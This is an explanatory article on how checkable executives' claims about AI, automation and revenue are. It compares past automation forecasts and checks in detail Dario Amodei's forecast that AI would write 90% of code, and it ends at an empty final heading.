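# Executives' claims about AI, automation and revenue, and how they compare with the evidence

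## What do executives claim about AI, and what makes a claim checkable?

Executives at companies that build or buy artificial intelligence regularly tell the public what the technology does, what it will soon do and how much money it brings in. They make these claims in interviews, blog posts, press releases and earnings calls, where managers of listed companies brief investors each quarter. Many of the claims are about work, especially programming. Some have come true and some have failed, but nobody can tell whether many others are true, because the speaker left out details needed to check them.

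The technology behind most of the claims is the large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write text of its own, including computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made these models famous. Programmers first used them as a kind of autocomplete, where the model suggests the next few words or lines as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or ignores the suggestion. A coding agent can take on a whole task, such as "fix this bug". It reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests, looks at the errors and tries again, without needing the engineer to approve each line. At the end it submits a change, usually for a person to review.

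### Who speaks, and what they sell

Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Both companies are AI labs, which build models and sell access to them, so a claim that AI can do a programmer's work is also a claim about their product. Sundar Pichai runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Google sells products at nearly every stage of the AI supply chain. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) listed chips, models, a platform for coding agents and the cloud service on which customers run them. Google's engineers also use these tools, so Pichai is both a seller and a user.

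Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at a trade show in January 2025 that AI agents are "the new digital workforce" and would create a multitrillion-dollar industry (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia designs the chips that most AI models run on, so it stands to sell more of them if the use of agents grows.

Companies that buy AI look more neutral than those that sell it, but they also sell shares. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced impressive results from its AI assistant in February 2024. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, noted that the company was reportedly talking to banks at that time about a stock market listing at a value of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had also told Altman that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". These interests don't make any of the executives wrong, but they are a reason to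 ask what evidence their claims rest on.

### Four kinds of claim

Forecasts are claims about the future, so no data can settle them on the day they are made. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that an AI agent would reach the coding and problem-solving abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" that year. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) puts this alongside two forecasts from March 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected 20–30%.

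The data needed to check a claim about present use already exist, but usually only inside the company. For example, in October 2024 Pichai (2024) told investors that AI was generating "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

Klarna made the best-known staffing announcement. According to OpenAI's customer story *Klarna*, Klarna's assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", meaning human customer service staff. OpenAI built the underlying model and published the story as advertising.

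The last kind of claim is a financial figure. Pichai reported that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that its cloud backlog reached $514 billion. Revenue here is money the company has booked for a period under accounting rules. Backlog is business that customers have signed up for but Google has not yet delivered, so adding the two gives no meaningful total. AI labs have often quoted a third figure, run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a short recent period up to a year.

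### What a check needs

People can check a claim only if it includes a quantity, a population (the things or people the quantity describes), a date and a way of measuring. Some of the four examples meet these requirements better than others.

| Claim | Quantity | Population | Date | Way of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's forecast | "a good mid-level engineer" | none given | 2025 | none given |
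| Pichai on code | more than a quarter | new code at Google | October 2024 | none given |
| Klarna on staffing | the work of 700 people | customer service chats | the assistant's first month | none given |
| Pichai on cloud revenue | up 82% | Google Cloud | second quarter of 2026 | accounting rules |

The last column is where most claims fall short, and Google's code shows how much can hang on it. Four months before Pichai's "more than a quarter", two of the company's own engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, put the AI-assisted share of code characters at 50%. They also published the formula:

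share = accepted characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted characters)

"Accepted" characters are those that an engineer took from an AI suggestion. The formula leaves out characters that engineers copied and pasted from elsewhere. Suppose an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the AI and pastes 600. The formula gives 300 ÷ 600, or 50%. If the denominator included the pasted text, the result would be 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%. It is unknown whether a difference like this explains the gap between the engineers' figure and their chief executive's, because Pichai did not define his. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that by April 2026 he had raised the number to 75%, from 50% the previous autumn. Those figures show a steep rise only if Google counted the same way each time.

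People who repeat a claim can lose track of the population it describes. Pichai spoke of new code, meaning code that engineers had recently added. Fortune's headline was *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024), which would include decades of older software. People also apply Google's number to programming in general, for which there is no good figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compared Google's figure with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. The survey covers a different population, includes code that AI only assisted with, and relies on respondents' impressions.

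A figure can look more general than it is when it comes from an unusual group. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that 98% of its employees use its Codex agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, pointed out that every number in the report came from OpenAI. Its staff are also very unlike typical office workers, and "use" might mean all day or once a week.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents is hard to reconstruct because the company doesn't show how it converted chats into people. OpenAI says customers needed 11 minutes to settle a query before the assistant was introduced. At that rate, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. But human agents often handle several chats at once, and many of the conversations may have been trivial, so 700 could be fair or even modest.

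Outsiders may be unable to check a claim even when it is complete. Chandra and Tabachnyk's definition is exact, but the logs behind it belong to Google. Financial figures are easier to check because a listed company must file accounts, auditors examine the annual ones, and false entries are punishable by law. The accounts show how fast Google's cloud revenue grew, but not how much of the growth came from AI, which is Pichai's interpretation.

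### Task, job and occupation

Claims that AI replaces workers are also hard to check unless it is clear whether AI replaces a task, a job or an occupation. A task is a single piece of work, such as writing a function or answering a refund request. The ILO (2007), the United Nations' labour agency, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. "Programmer" is an occupation. One programmer's job may include writing code, reviewing colleagues' code, finding out what a customer wants and being on call when the system breaks at night. An AI system that writes all the code has automated one of those tasks. The job may then shrink, change or disappear. The occupation as a whole may change differently, because customers can order more software when it gets cheaper.

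Estimates of how many jobs automation threatens depend heavily on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, a 2026 paper, recounts the best-known case. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts rate how readily computers could take over whole occupations, and estimated that 47% of jobs were at high risk. When Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the separate tasks within those occupations, the estimate for rich countries fell to 9–14%.

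Researchers now mostly score "exposure", which readers easily mistake for job loss. The most cited scores come from a 2023 paper by an OpenAI-led team, which counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. By that test, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object that policy analysts use these numbers to predict who will lose work, which the scores were never meant to do. The scores also depend on which model assigns them. Lund and colleagues cite a replication that gave three newer models the same scoring rules and got average exposure levels that differed 3.6-fold.

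Several steps lie between exposure to AI and a lost job. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a firm has to adopt the technology and then reassign particular tasks to it before employment may change. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses "displacement" only for a net fall in the demand for labour after both substitution and higher productivity have had their effect.

Some evidence from software firms suggests that a firm's output can rise much less than its programmers' productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms took up AI assistants and agents at different times, they could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Coding productivity rose with both kinds of tool, but output and employment did not change to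 match. For agents, Chen and Stratton trace this to code review, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. So an executive's claim that AI made programmers faster can be true even if the firm ships only a little more software and employs about as many people.

### A vague forecast, rewritten

In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The forecast has a deadline, but its other terms are vague. "May" doesn't specify a likelihood, and an agent could join the workforce by doing one errand for one firm. Altman also doesn't define how large a material change is or how many companies have to show it. The forecast was true almost as soon as he published it on a generous reading, and could be years early on a strict one, so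 no result for 2025 could have proved it wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that prominent commentators are good at "appearing to go out on a limb" without naming conditions, a time frame or a likelihood. His research team wanted to compare famous pundits with its own best forecasters, but it couldn't score the pundits because they so rarely make testable claims, according to the Good Judgment Project's *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015).

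A version of Altman's forecast that could fail might run like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

> By the end of 2025, at least one in ten US software companies with more than 100 engineers will use AI agents that take a bug from report to submitted fix without step-by-step instructions. In the last quarter of the year, those companies will release at least 20% more finished features per engineer than they would have without agents, estimated by comparing them with similar companies that have not yet adopted agents. The probability that both predictions are correct is 70%.

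This prediction is wrong if only 4% of the companies use such agents, or if many do but output rises by only 5%. It is narrower than what Altman wrote, because it leaves out law firms, banks and everyone else. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a finished feature. A forecaster can cover more ground by writing more predictions like it.

The probability matters because readers put very different odds on the same words. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what likelihood they had meant by the wording of a 1951 report on a possible invasion, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, according to a text from the Wharton Leadership Center. A "may" can also be lost when a claim is repeated. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted Altman's sentence correctly but opened by saying that agents "will" join the workforce.

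### False, misleading, mistaken or late

An executive who makes an error is seldom lying, though people who catch the error often call it a lie. A statement is false if the facts contradict it when the speaker makes it. If Google's logs had shown that AI wrote a tenth of new code in October 2024, Pichai's claim that it wrote "more than a quarter" would have been false by whatever measure the logs used.

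A true statement can also mislead. Klarna's claim that its assistant does the work of 700 people describes a volume of work, but anyone who hears it is likely to picture 700 people leaving. Klarna's headcount had dropped by about a quarter, but a spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the drop, although it was now part of the reason for a hiring freeze outside engineering.

If a speaker had reasons for a forecast and gave the odds honestly, its failure is an ordinary mistake, and a single miss may not even be that. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the health care law known as Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a New York Times journalist called the forecast wrong, although the market had given that outcome a 25% chance. To judge whether someone's 75% forecasts are reliable, we need to see how often many of them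 come true. Overclaiming, by contrast, means stating more about what AI does, will do or earns than the speaker's evidence supports at the time, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

Finally, a forecast may come true late, or only in some places. Krishna's forecast that AI would write 20–30% of code was the cautious one in March 2025, but by that autumn Google was reporting that AI wrote 50% of its new code, so his forecast was too low for that company. Nobody can judge his forecast or the higher ones for the industry as a whole, because the industry-wide share hasn't been measured. A fair verdict on such a forecast has to say where and in which month it applies.

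## How did earlier forecasts of automated professions turn out?

Scientists and executives have predicted the end of whole professions since the 1950s, and the deadlines of the best-known predictions have passed. Such a forecast comes true only if the technology becomes able to do the work, employers adopt it, the automated task makes up most of the job, and demand does not grow much as the work gets cheaper. Well-known forecasts have failed on each of these conditions.

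### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, helped found AI research and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In a 1957 lecture that he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He also said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to the blog Conversable Economist (2020). Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that Simon still stood by his timetable seven years later, although no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice.

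In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon still expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines outdid them by the least. Quoted alone, Simon's sentence sounds like a forecast that people would have no work left.

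Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes an example from Simon. Suppose computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm with limited computer time would gain more by using it for arithmetic, so the share of bookkeepers on its staff would fall and the share of stenographers would rise.

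Simon was wrong about capability. In the same essay he said that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years", and that he would be surprised if matching the brain's problem-solving took more than a decade. He and Newell thought reasoning was symbol manipulation, so a programmer who could write down the rules could reproduce the thought. Langlois explains that this proved so hard because even someone making a midnight snack relies on a huge number of unstated assumptions about fridges and food, which a computer lacks. By 1985 no machine could run an office. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, forty years after Simon's lecture.

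His forecasts about how people would work were more accurate. He expected machines to take over routine work while people moved into maintenance, design, management and personal services. Langlois judged that these predictions held up "remarkably well".

### Programming without programmers

In 1959 a committee began to design COBOL, a programming language for business that reads a little like English. A typical instruction is "MOVE amount TO total". The committee aimed to have more people programming, and *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026) quotes its view that "more people should be able to program". Gorelik, who teaches computer science, says many people also hoped that managers would read COBOL and perhaps write it. He doesn't name anyone who predicted this, and managers still don't write COBOL.

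The promises were bolder by 1981. A small British company began selling The Last One, a program that generated code from options users picked in menus. Its creator called it "the last human-produced program that needs to be written". At about the same time, James Martin, a computing consultant, published *Application Development Without Programmers*.

Martin's preface was more cautious than his title. Willison (2025), in *Application development without programmers*, quotes him as arguing that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Others also saw this shortage. *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, reported that there were too few programmers and systems analysts to meet demand. Companies were therefore installing software that let staff in other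 departments run their own queries and reports, and sometimes build whole applications.

That part of the forecast came true. Millions of people who would never call themselves programmers now build spreadsheets. But the number of programmers can grow even as the number per computer falls. If a country goes from 1,000 computers and 5,000 programmers to a million computers and 500,000 programmers, the number of programmers per computer drops from five to a half while the profession becomes a hundred times larger.

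Other people did predict that the profession would shrink. In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran an article headlined "programming, a profession with no future", which Gorelik has kept. It quoted a specialist, Ezra Ben-Kochav, who said that new tools needed less expertise and cut development time in half, and who cited American studies that found fewer students choosing computer science. Simon had gone further in the 1960s, writing that the programming occupation was more likely to "become extinct" than all-powerful. Willison records that the AI researcher Andrew Ng quoted this line in 2025 to disagree with it, arguing that more people should learn to code as coding gets easier.

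According to Gorelik, the combined number of "computer programmers" and "software developers" in the US grew by about half between 2000 and 2019, which doesn't fit the idea of a dying profession. In 2000 there were about 700,000 of each. By 2019 there were only 425,000 programmers but 1.71 million developers. In these statistics, a programmer writes code to somebody else's design, while a developer also works out what the software should do. Gorelik concludes that the narrow job shrank and the broad one grew, which is plausible, though some employers may just have given the same work a more impressive title. He has no counts for the 1980s, so his figures don't show how that decade's tools affected hiring.

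The tools of the 1980s worked well enough for companies to adopt them. Those who expected the profession to disappear wrongly assumed that writing code was the whole job and that demand for software was fixed.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists at the same tasks within five years, or ten at most.

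The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice. The prediction was at least partly right. Knowable Magazine says AI now "matches or exceeds" the performance of radiologists. A May 2025 New York Times article, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), is more cautious. It says AI typically excels at finding and measuring one specific abnormality, such as a lung lesion. A radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan, including things nobody was looking for.

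Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be bad. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open positions, about a fifth of which had been vacant for more than 60 days. Training takes years, so if medical schools and students had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be worse.

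In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton explained what went wrong with his forecast. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time reading scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and see patients, and some perform procedures. He had also overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. The radiologist's time is a large part of what a scan costs, so when AI speeds up the reading, hospitals can do more scans.

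An example with invented numbers shows how these two mistakes combine. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each scan takes. The same number of patients now takes 75% as much of their time, so a hospital would still need three quarters of its radiologists. If it then treats a third more patients, it needs as many radiologists as before.

Demand did rise, with radiologists' caseloads growing by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. But AI was only part of the reason, because Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance. Rules also slowed the adoption of AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would employ without that rule.

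Hinton hasn't given up the forecast. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In the 2026 interview he said he had been "way early", and that AI would eventually read nearly all scans while radiologists kept doing the rest of their work.

### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has been forecasting driverless cars for more than a decade. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists some of his early predictions. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2017 he thought people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

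Musk made his most famous forecast at an investor event on 22 April 2019, when he said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year, "for sure" (The Next Web, *Elon Musk's roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes*, 2019). Tesla began a test with passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using 10 or 12 cars, Fortune reported. A year later, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) described a debate over whether the system in Tesla's cars was still at Level 2 or "effectively" at Level 4. At Level 2 a person has to supervise at all times, while at Level 4 the car needs no supervision within set limits, such as a particular city.

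Tesla had published figures that should have made Musk more careful. In its July 2016 plan, the company said regulators around the world would probably want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving the technology. Its cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching the total would take about five and a half years, until early 2022. The fleet was growing, so it might have taken less time, but the dates Musk gave were in 2017 and 2019.

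The missing step was mainly capability, because the cars could not yet drive safely without supervision. Musk was right that driverless taxis were coming, but wrong about the scale, the date and which company would get there first. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, the year Musk had named. As of 2026, it operates in several American cities.

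Taxi drivers may also have less protection than radiologists once the technology works. Driving takes up most of their working day, so they have fewer other tasks to move into.

### What past failures can show

Gorelik points out that people have announced the end of programming about once a decade since 1959, while the number of people who program has kept growing. He thinks anyone who hears the prediction again should want more than an assurance of "this time for sure". That is sensible advice about predictions with deadlines, but the record of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems.

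People remember the most extreme forecasts. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. So even at the end of AI's most optimistic period, most researchers did not share Simon's optimism. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), Katja Grace, a researcher who collected published forecasts of human-level AI, was also unpersuaded that the failure of old forecasts is a reason to distrust new ones.

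Simon's forecast failed because of the limits of computers at the time, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can do now. Minsky told Burck in 1964 that a computer capable of "a reasonable conversation" might take ten years, or five with hard work, or might never come if researchers loafed. It took almost sixty years, so a forecast of "never" would also have been wrong. Langlois, writing in 2002, gave American road transport as an example of routine work that would be costly to automate. The Last One could only assemble programs from a menu, whereas today's coding agents work from ordinary written instructions. Gorelik uses a coding agent every day and accepts that it writes code in a way no earlier tool could.

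The reasons that jobs survived even when the technology worked do carry over from the past. Radiologists and programmers had other tasks, and demand for their work grew. But both reasons depend on some work remaining that only people can do, or that the law requires them to do. If AI could handle every part of a radiologist's job, doubling the number of scans would not create work for more radiologists. Gorelik believes that no tool has ever taken over deciding what a program should do. This is true of COBOL and the menus of the 1980s, but those tools couldn't attempt it.

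Demand also doesn't grow in every line of work. Hinton now expects call centre staff to lose their jobs, because customers won't complain much more when complaints become cheaper to answer. His interviewer replied that when companies use AI for simple questions, their staff spend longer on the remaining calls and can do more for those customers. Whether that keeps as many people employed depends on how much companies will pay for the longer calls.

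## Did AI come to write 90% of code?

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is easier to check than most, because it had a number and a deadline. He made it on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. When the deadline passed, AI was writing perhaps half of the new code at Anthropic and at Google, and probably less in most other places. By late 2026, 90% was about right for Anthropic but still too high for the industry.

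### The wording

Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei what AI would do to jobs (official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Amodei replied that coding was one of the areas where AI was improving fastest, and that "we are not far from the world" in which it writes 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

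The deadline for 90% was therefore between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the deadline for "essentially all" was 10 March 2026. Amodei was surer of the first ("I think we'll be there") than of the second ("we may be"), but others soon ignored this difference. A photo caption in Fore's article, published three days after his remarks, had him saying that AI would be writing all code "this time next year".

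He also said that programmers would still decide what an app was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. The forecast was about the share of code AI would write, so it could come true even if every programmer kept their job.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it. "The code" most naturally means all code everywhere, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own engineers, the people he was best placed to observe.

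### Ninety per cent of what?

Programmers usually keep their shared code in a repository and propose each change to it as a pull request. If reviewers accept the request, somebody merges the new lines into the software. Companies can count merged lines fairly easily, but they still have to decide which ones count as written by AI.

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. AI drafted 9,000 of them, of which 4,000 were tests, which check that the software works, and 5,000 were product code, which customers use. People wrote the other 1,000 lines of product code and rewrote 2,000 of the AI's product lines before merging.

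| What the team counts | AI's lines | All lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines drafted | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Lines surviving unedited | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| Product code surviving unedited | 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |

The head of this team could truthfully give any of the three numbers. Engineers also often have AI write short scripts that they run once and delete. If the AI wrote 10,000 lines of those in the same month, counting them would raise its share of everything drafted to 19,000 out of 20,000 lines, or 95%.

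### At the deadline

In September 2025, journalists judged the forecast against the whole industry and found that it had failed. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which gave Amodei an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that reached production, meaning software in real use. It based these estimates on various industry surveys, so the grade is not a serious measurement.

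In the same article, Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the AI startup Julius AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing, or at least drafting, 90% of front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for back-end code, which runs on servers. So the forecast may have come true on time for front-end code.

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere nearly a reality* compared the 90% forecast with the shares that large companies had disclosed, which were more than 25% at Google and about 30% at Microsoft. Google's figure was almost a year old by then. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai had raised it to around 30% earlier in 2025 and that it reached 50% that autumn. The ITPro article was right that the forecast had not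 come true, but its old Google figure made AI's share look smaller than it was.

Microsoft's figure is much vaguer than Google's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Zuckerberg in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" was "probably all written by software". Many people have since repeated the number without the "maybe". Nadella probably meant new code, since AI can hardly have written 30% of everything in Microsoft's repositories. "Written by software" could also include older tools that generate routine code without AI.

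### "Absolutely true"

Amodei denied that his forecast had been wrong. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought the forecast had failed only because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff began to repeat this as 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei qualified the claim, saying it was true "on many teams, you know, not uniformly".

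The qualification matters. If, for example, AI wrote only half of the code on teams that produced a fifth of Anthropic's code, it would have had to write all of the code on the other teams for the company-wide average to reach 90%. News articles nevertheless reported the 90% figure as applying to the whole of Anthropic.

The most careful outside check is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood charitably read the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone. It counted only code that engineers merge into a codebase, where colleagues might use it or the company might release it. This excludes code that models produce during their own training, and probably most single-use scripts. It includes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing experiment results, as long as it is the sort of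 thing engineers make.

Redwood had no access to Anthropic's logs. It worked from Amodei's public remarks and from private conversations with Anthropic employees. One employee had said at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood concluded was false. Its own estimates were:

- about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams
- "more like 50%" of merged lines across the company
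- closer to 90% than to 50% of all code that was useful in any way, including scripts that engineers ran once

Redwood also estimated how badly the forecast had missed. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, and Redwood took him to be roughly 65% confident of reaching 90% within six. Redwood now expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months. It calculated that Amodei had done "a little over 1 bit" worse than the analysis's own author, who had expected the forecast to fail. This is a modest loss, since a forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability. If Amodei gave failure a 35% chance, someone who gave it 70% would have beaten him by one bit.

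Redwood was more bothered by Amodei's phrase "absolutely true" than by the missed prediction. It argued that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, unless Anthropic backs them with something more precise. That seems fair, although Redwood's 50% figure is an informed guess based partly on conversations nobody else can check. Amodei may have meant the broader count, which includes scripts. If so, he was close to right, but he should have said what he was counting.

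### From 90% to 100%

By January 2026 some engineers at the labs were claiming more than Amodei had forecast. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, hadn't written any code by hand for over two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, "each one 100% written by Claude". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" also gave a figure of 100% and was glad to be done with programming, which "always sucked".

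There is no particular reason to doubt what these two said about their own work, but Cherny leads the team that makes the tool, so he is far from a typical user. He also said that the share across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", but an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70% and 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code itself.

Amodei had given the same range in September. Either the share barely changed over the next four months, while Anthropic's engineers were rapidly handing more work to Claude, or the September figure was too high or based on a broader measure.

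In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about his predictions. Amodei said that the 90% "happened, at least at some places", namely at Anthropic and among many users of its models. He remembered making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. The error, though probably innocent, makes him look closer to meeting the forecast's six-month deadline.

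Amodei also called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed progressively stronger ones: 100% of lines, then 90% and later 100% of the tasks that software engineers do today (including testing features, setting up computers and writing memos), and finally a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He complained that people had taken his forecast about lines to mean that fall in demand. At Davos a month earlier, he had made a much bolder forecast, that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

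### Anthropic publishes a measurement

Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and explain how it was measured. Anthropic has since done most of this. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Amodei had therefore predicted a rise from a few per cent to 90% within six months. The actual rise to over 80% was still very fast, but it took about fifteen months.

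According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders kept giving a higher number because their "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. This fits Redwood's guess that the two ways of counting produced very different figures.

Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its system for tracing lines back to Claude misses some of them, and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. If, out of 100 merged lines, Anthropic traced 82 to Claude, conventional tools generated 8 and people wrote 10, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 89% of those that either Claude or a person wrote. The true figure in May may therefore have been close to 90%, though Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown needed to check this.

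Anthropic made its S-1 public in October 2026. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported on the filing in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which put the share of code written by Claude at 90%. The title refers only to Claude's own code, which may be a narrower category than all the code Anthropic merges.

### A larger pile of code

None of these percentages measures how much work AI has taken over from people, because the total amount of code has grown enormously. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 160 are still more than the engineer merged before. Some of those 160 will be automatically generated, so the engineer probably types less than in 2024,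 but Claude's share could have reached 80% without anybody typing less.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) made this argument a year after the forecast. The technology blog had saved Amodei's prediction expecting to laugh at it, then decided it might well be true of all the lines written that day. It argued that AI was producing apps and services that nobody would otherwise have made, while people perhaps wrote about as much code as before. If people write 1,000 lines and AI adds 10,000, AI's share is 91%. The blog offered no data, but the explanation is plausible.

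It also means that a high share can go with a fairly small gain in productivity. Redwood guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that this couldn't be true of merged code unless its quality had collapsed, and would have expected at least a fourfold gain. Anthropic's own evidence suggests a gain somewhere in between. It called the eightfold rise in lines "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

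Patel objected to the measure because compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already "write all the lines of software". Programmers stopped writing most of those instructions decades ago, and the figure of 100% doesn't measure how much time this saved. Amodei agreed with him. Chen and Stratton found that code review holds back firms' output, which is another reason not to treat a share of lines as a gain in finished software.

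### The rest of the industry

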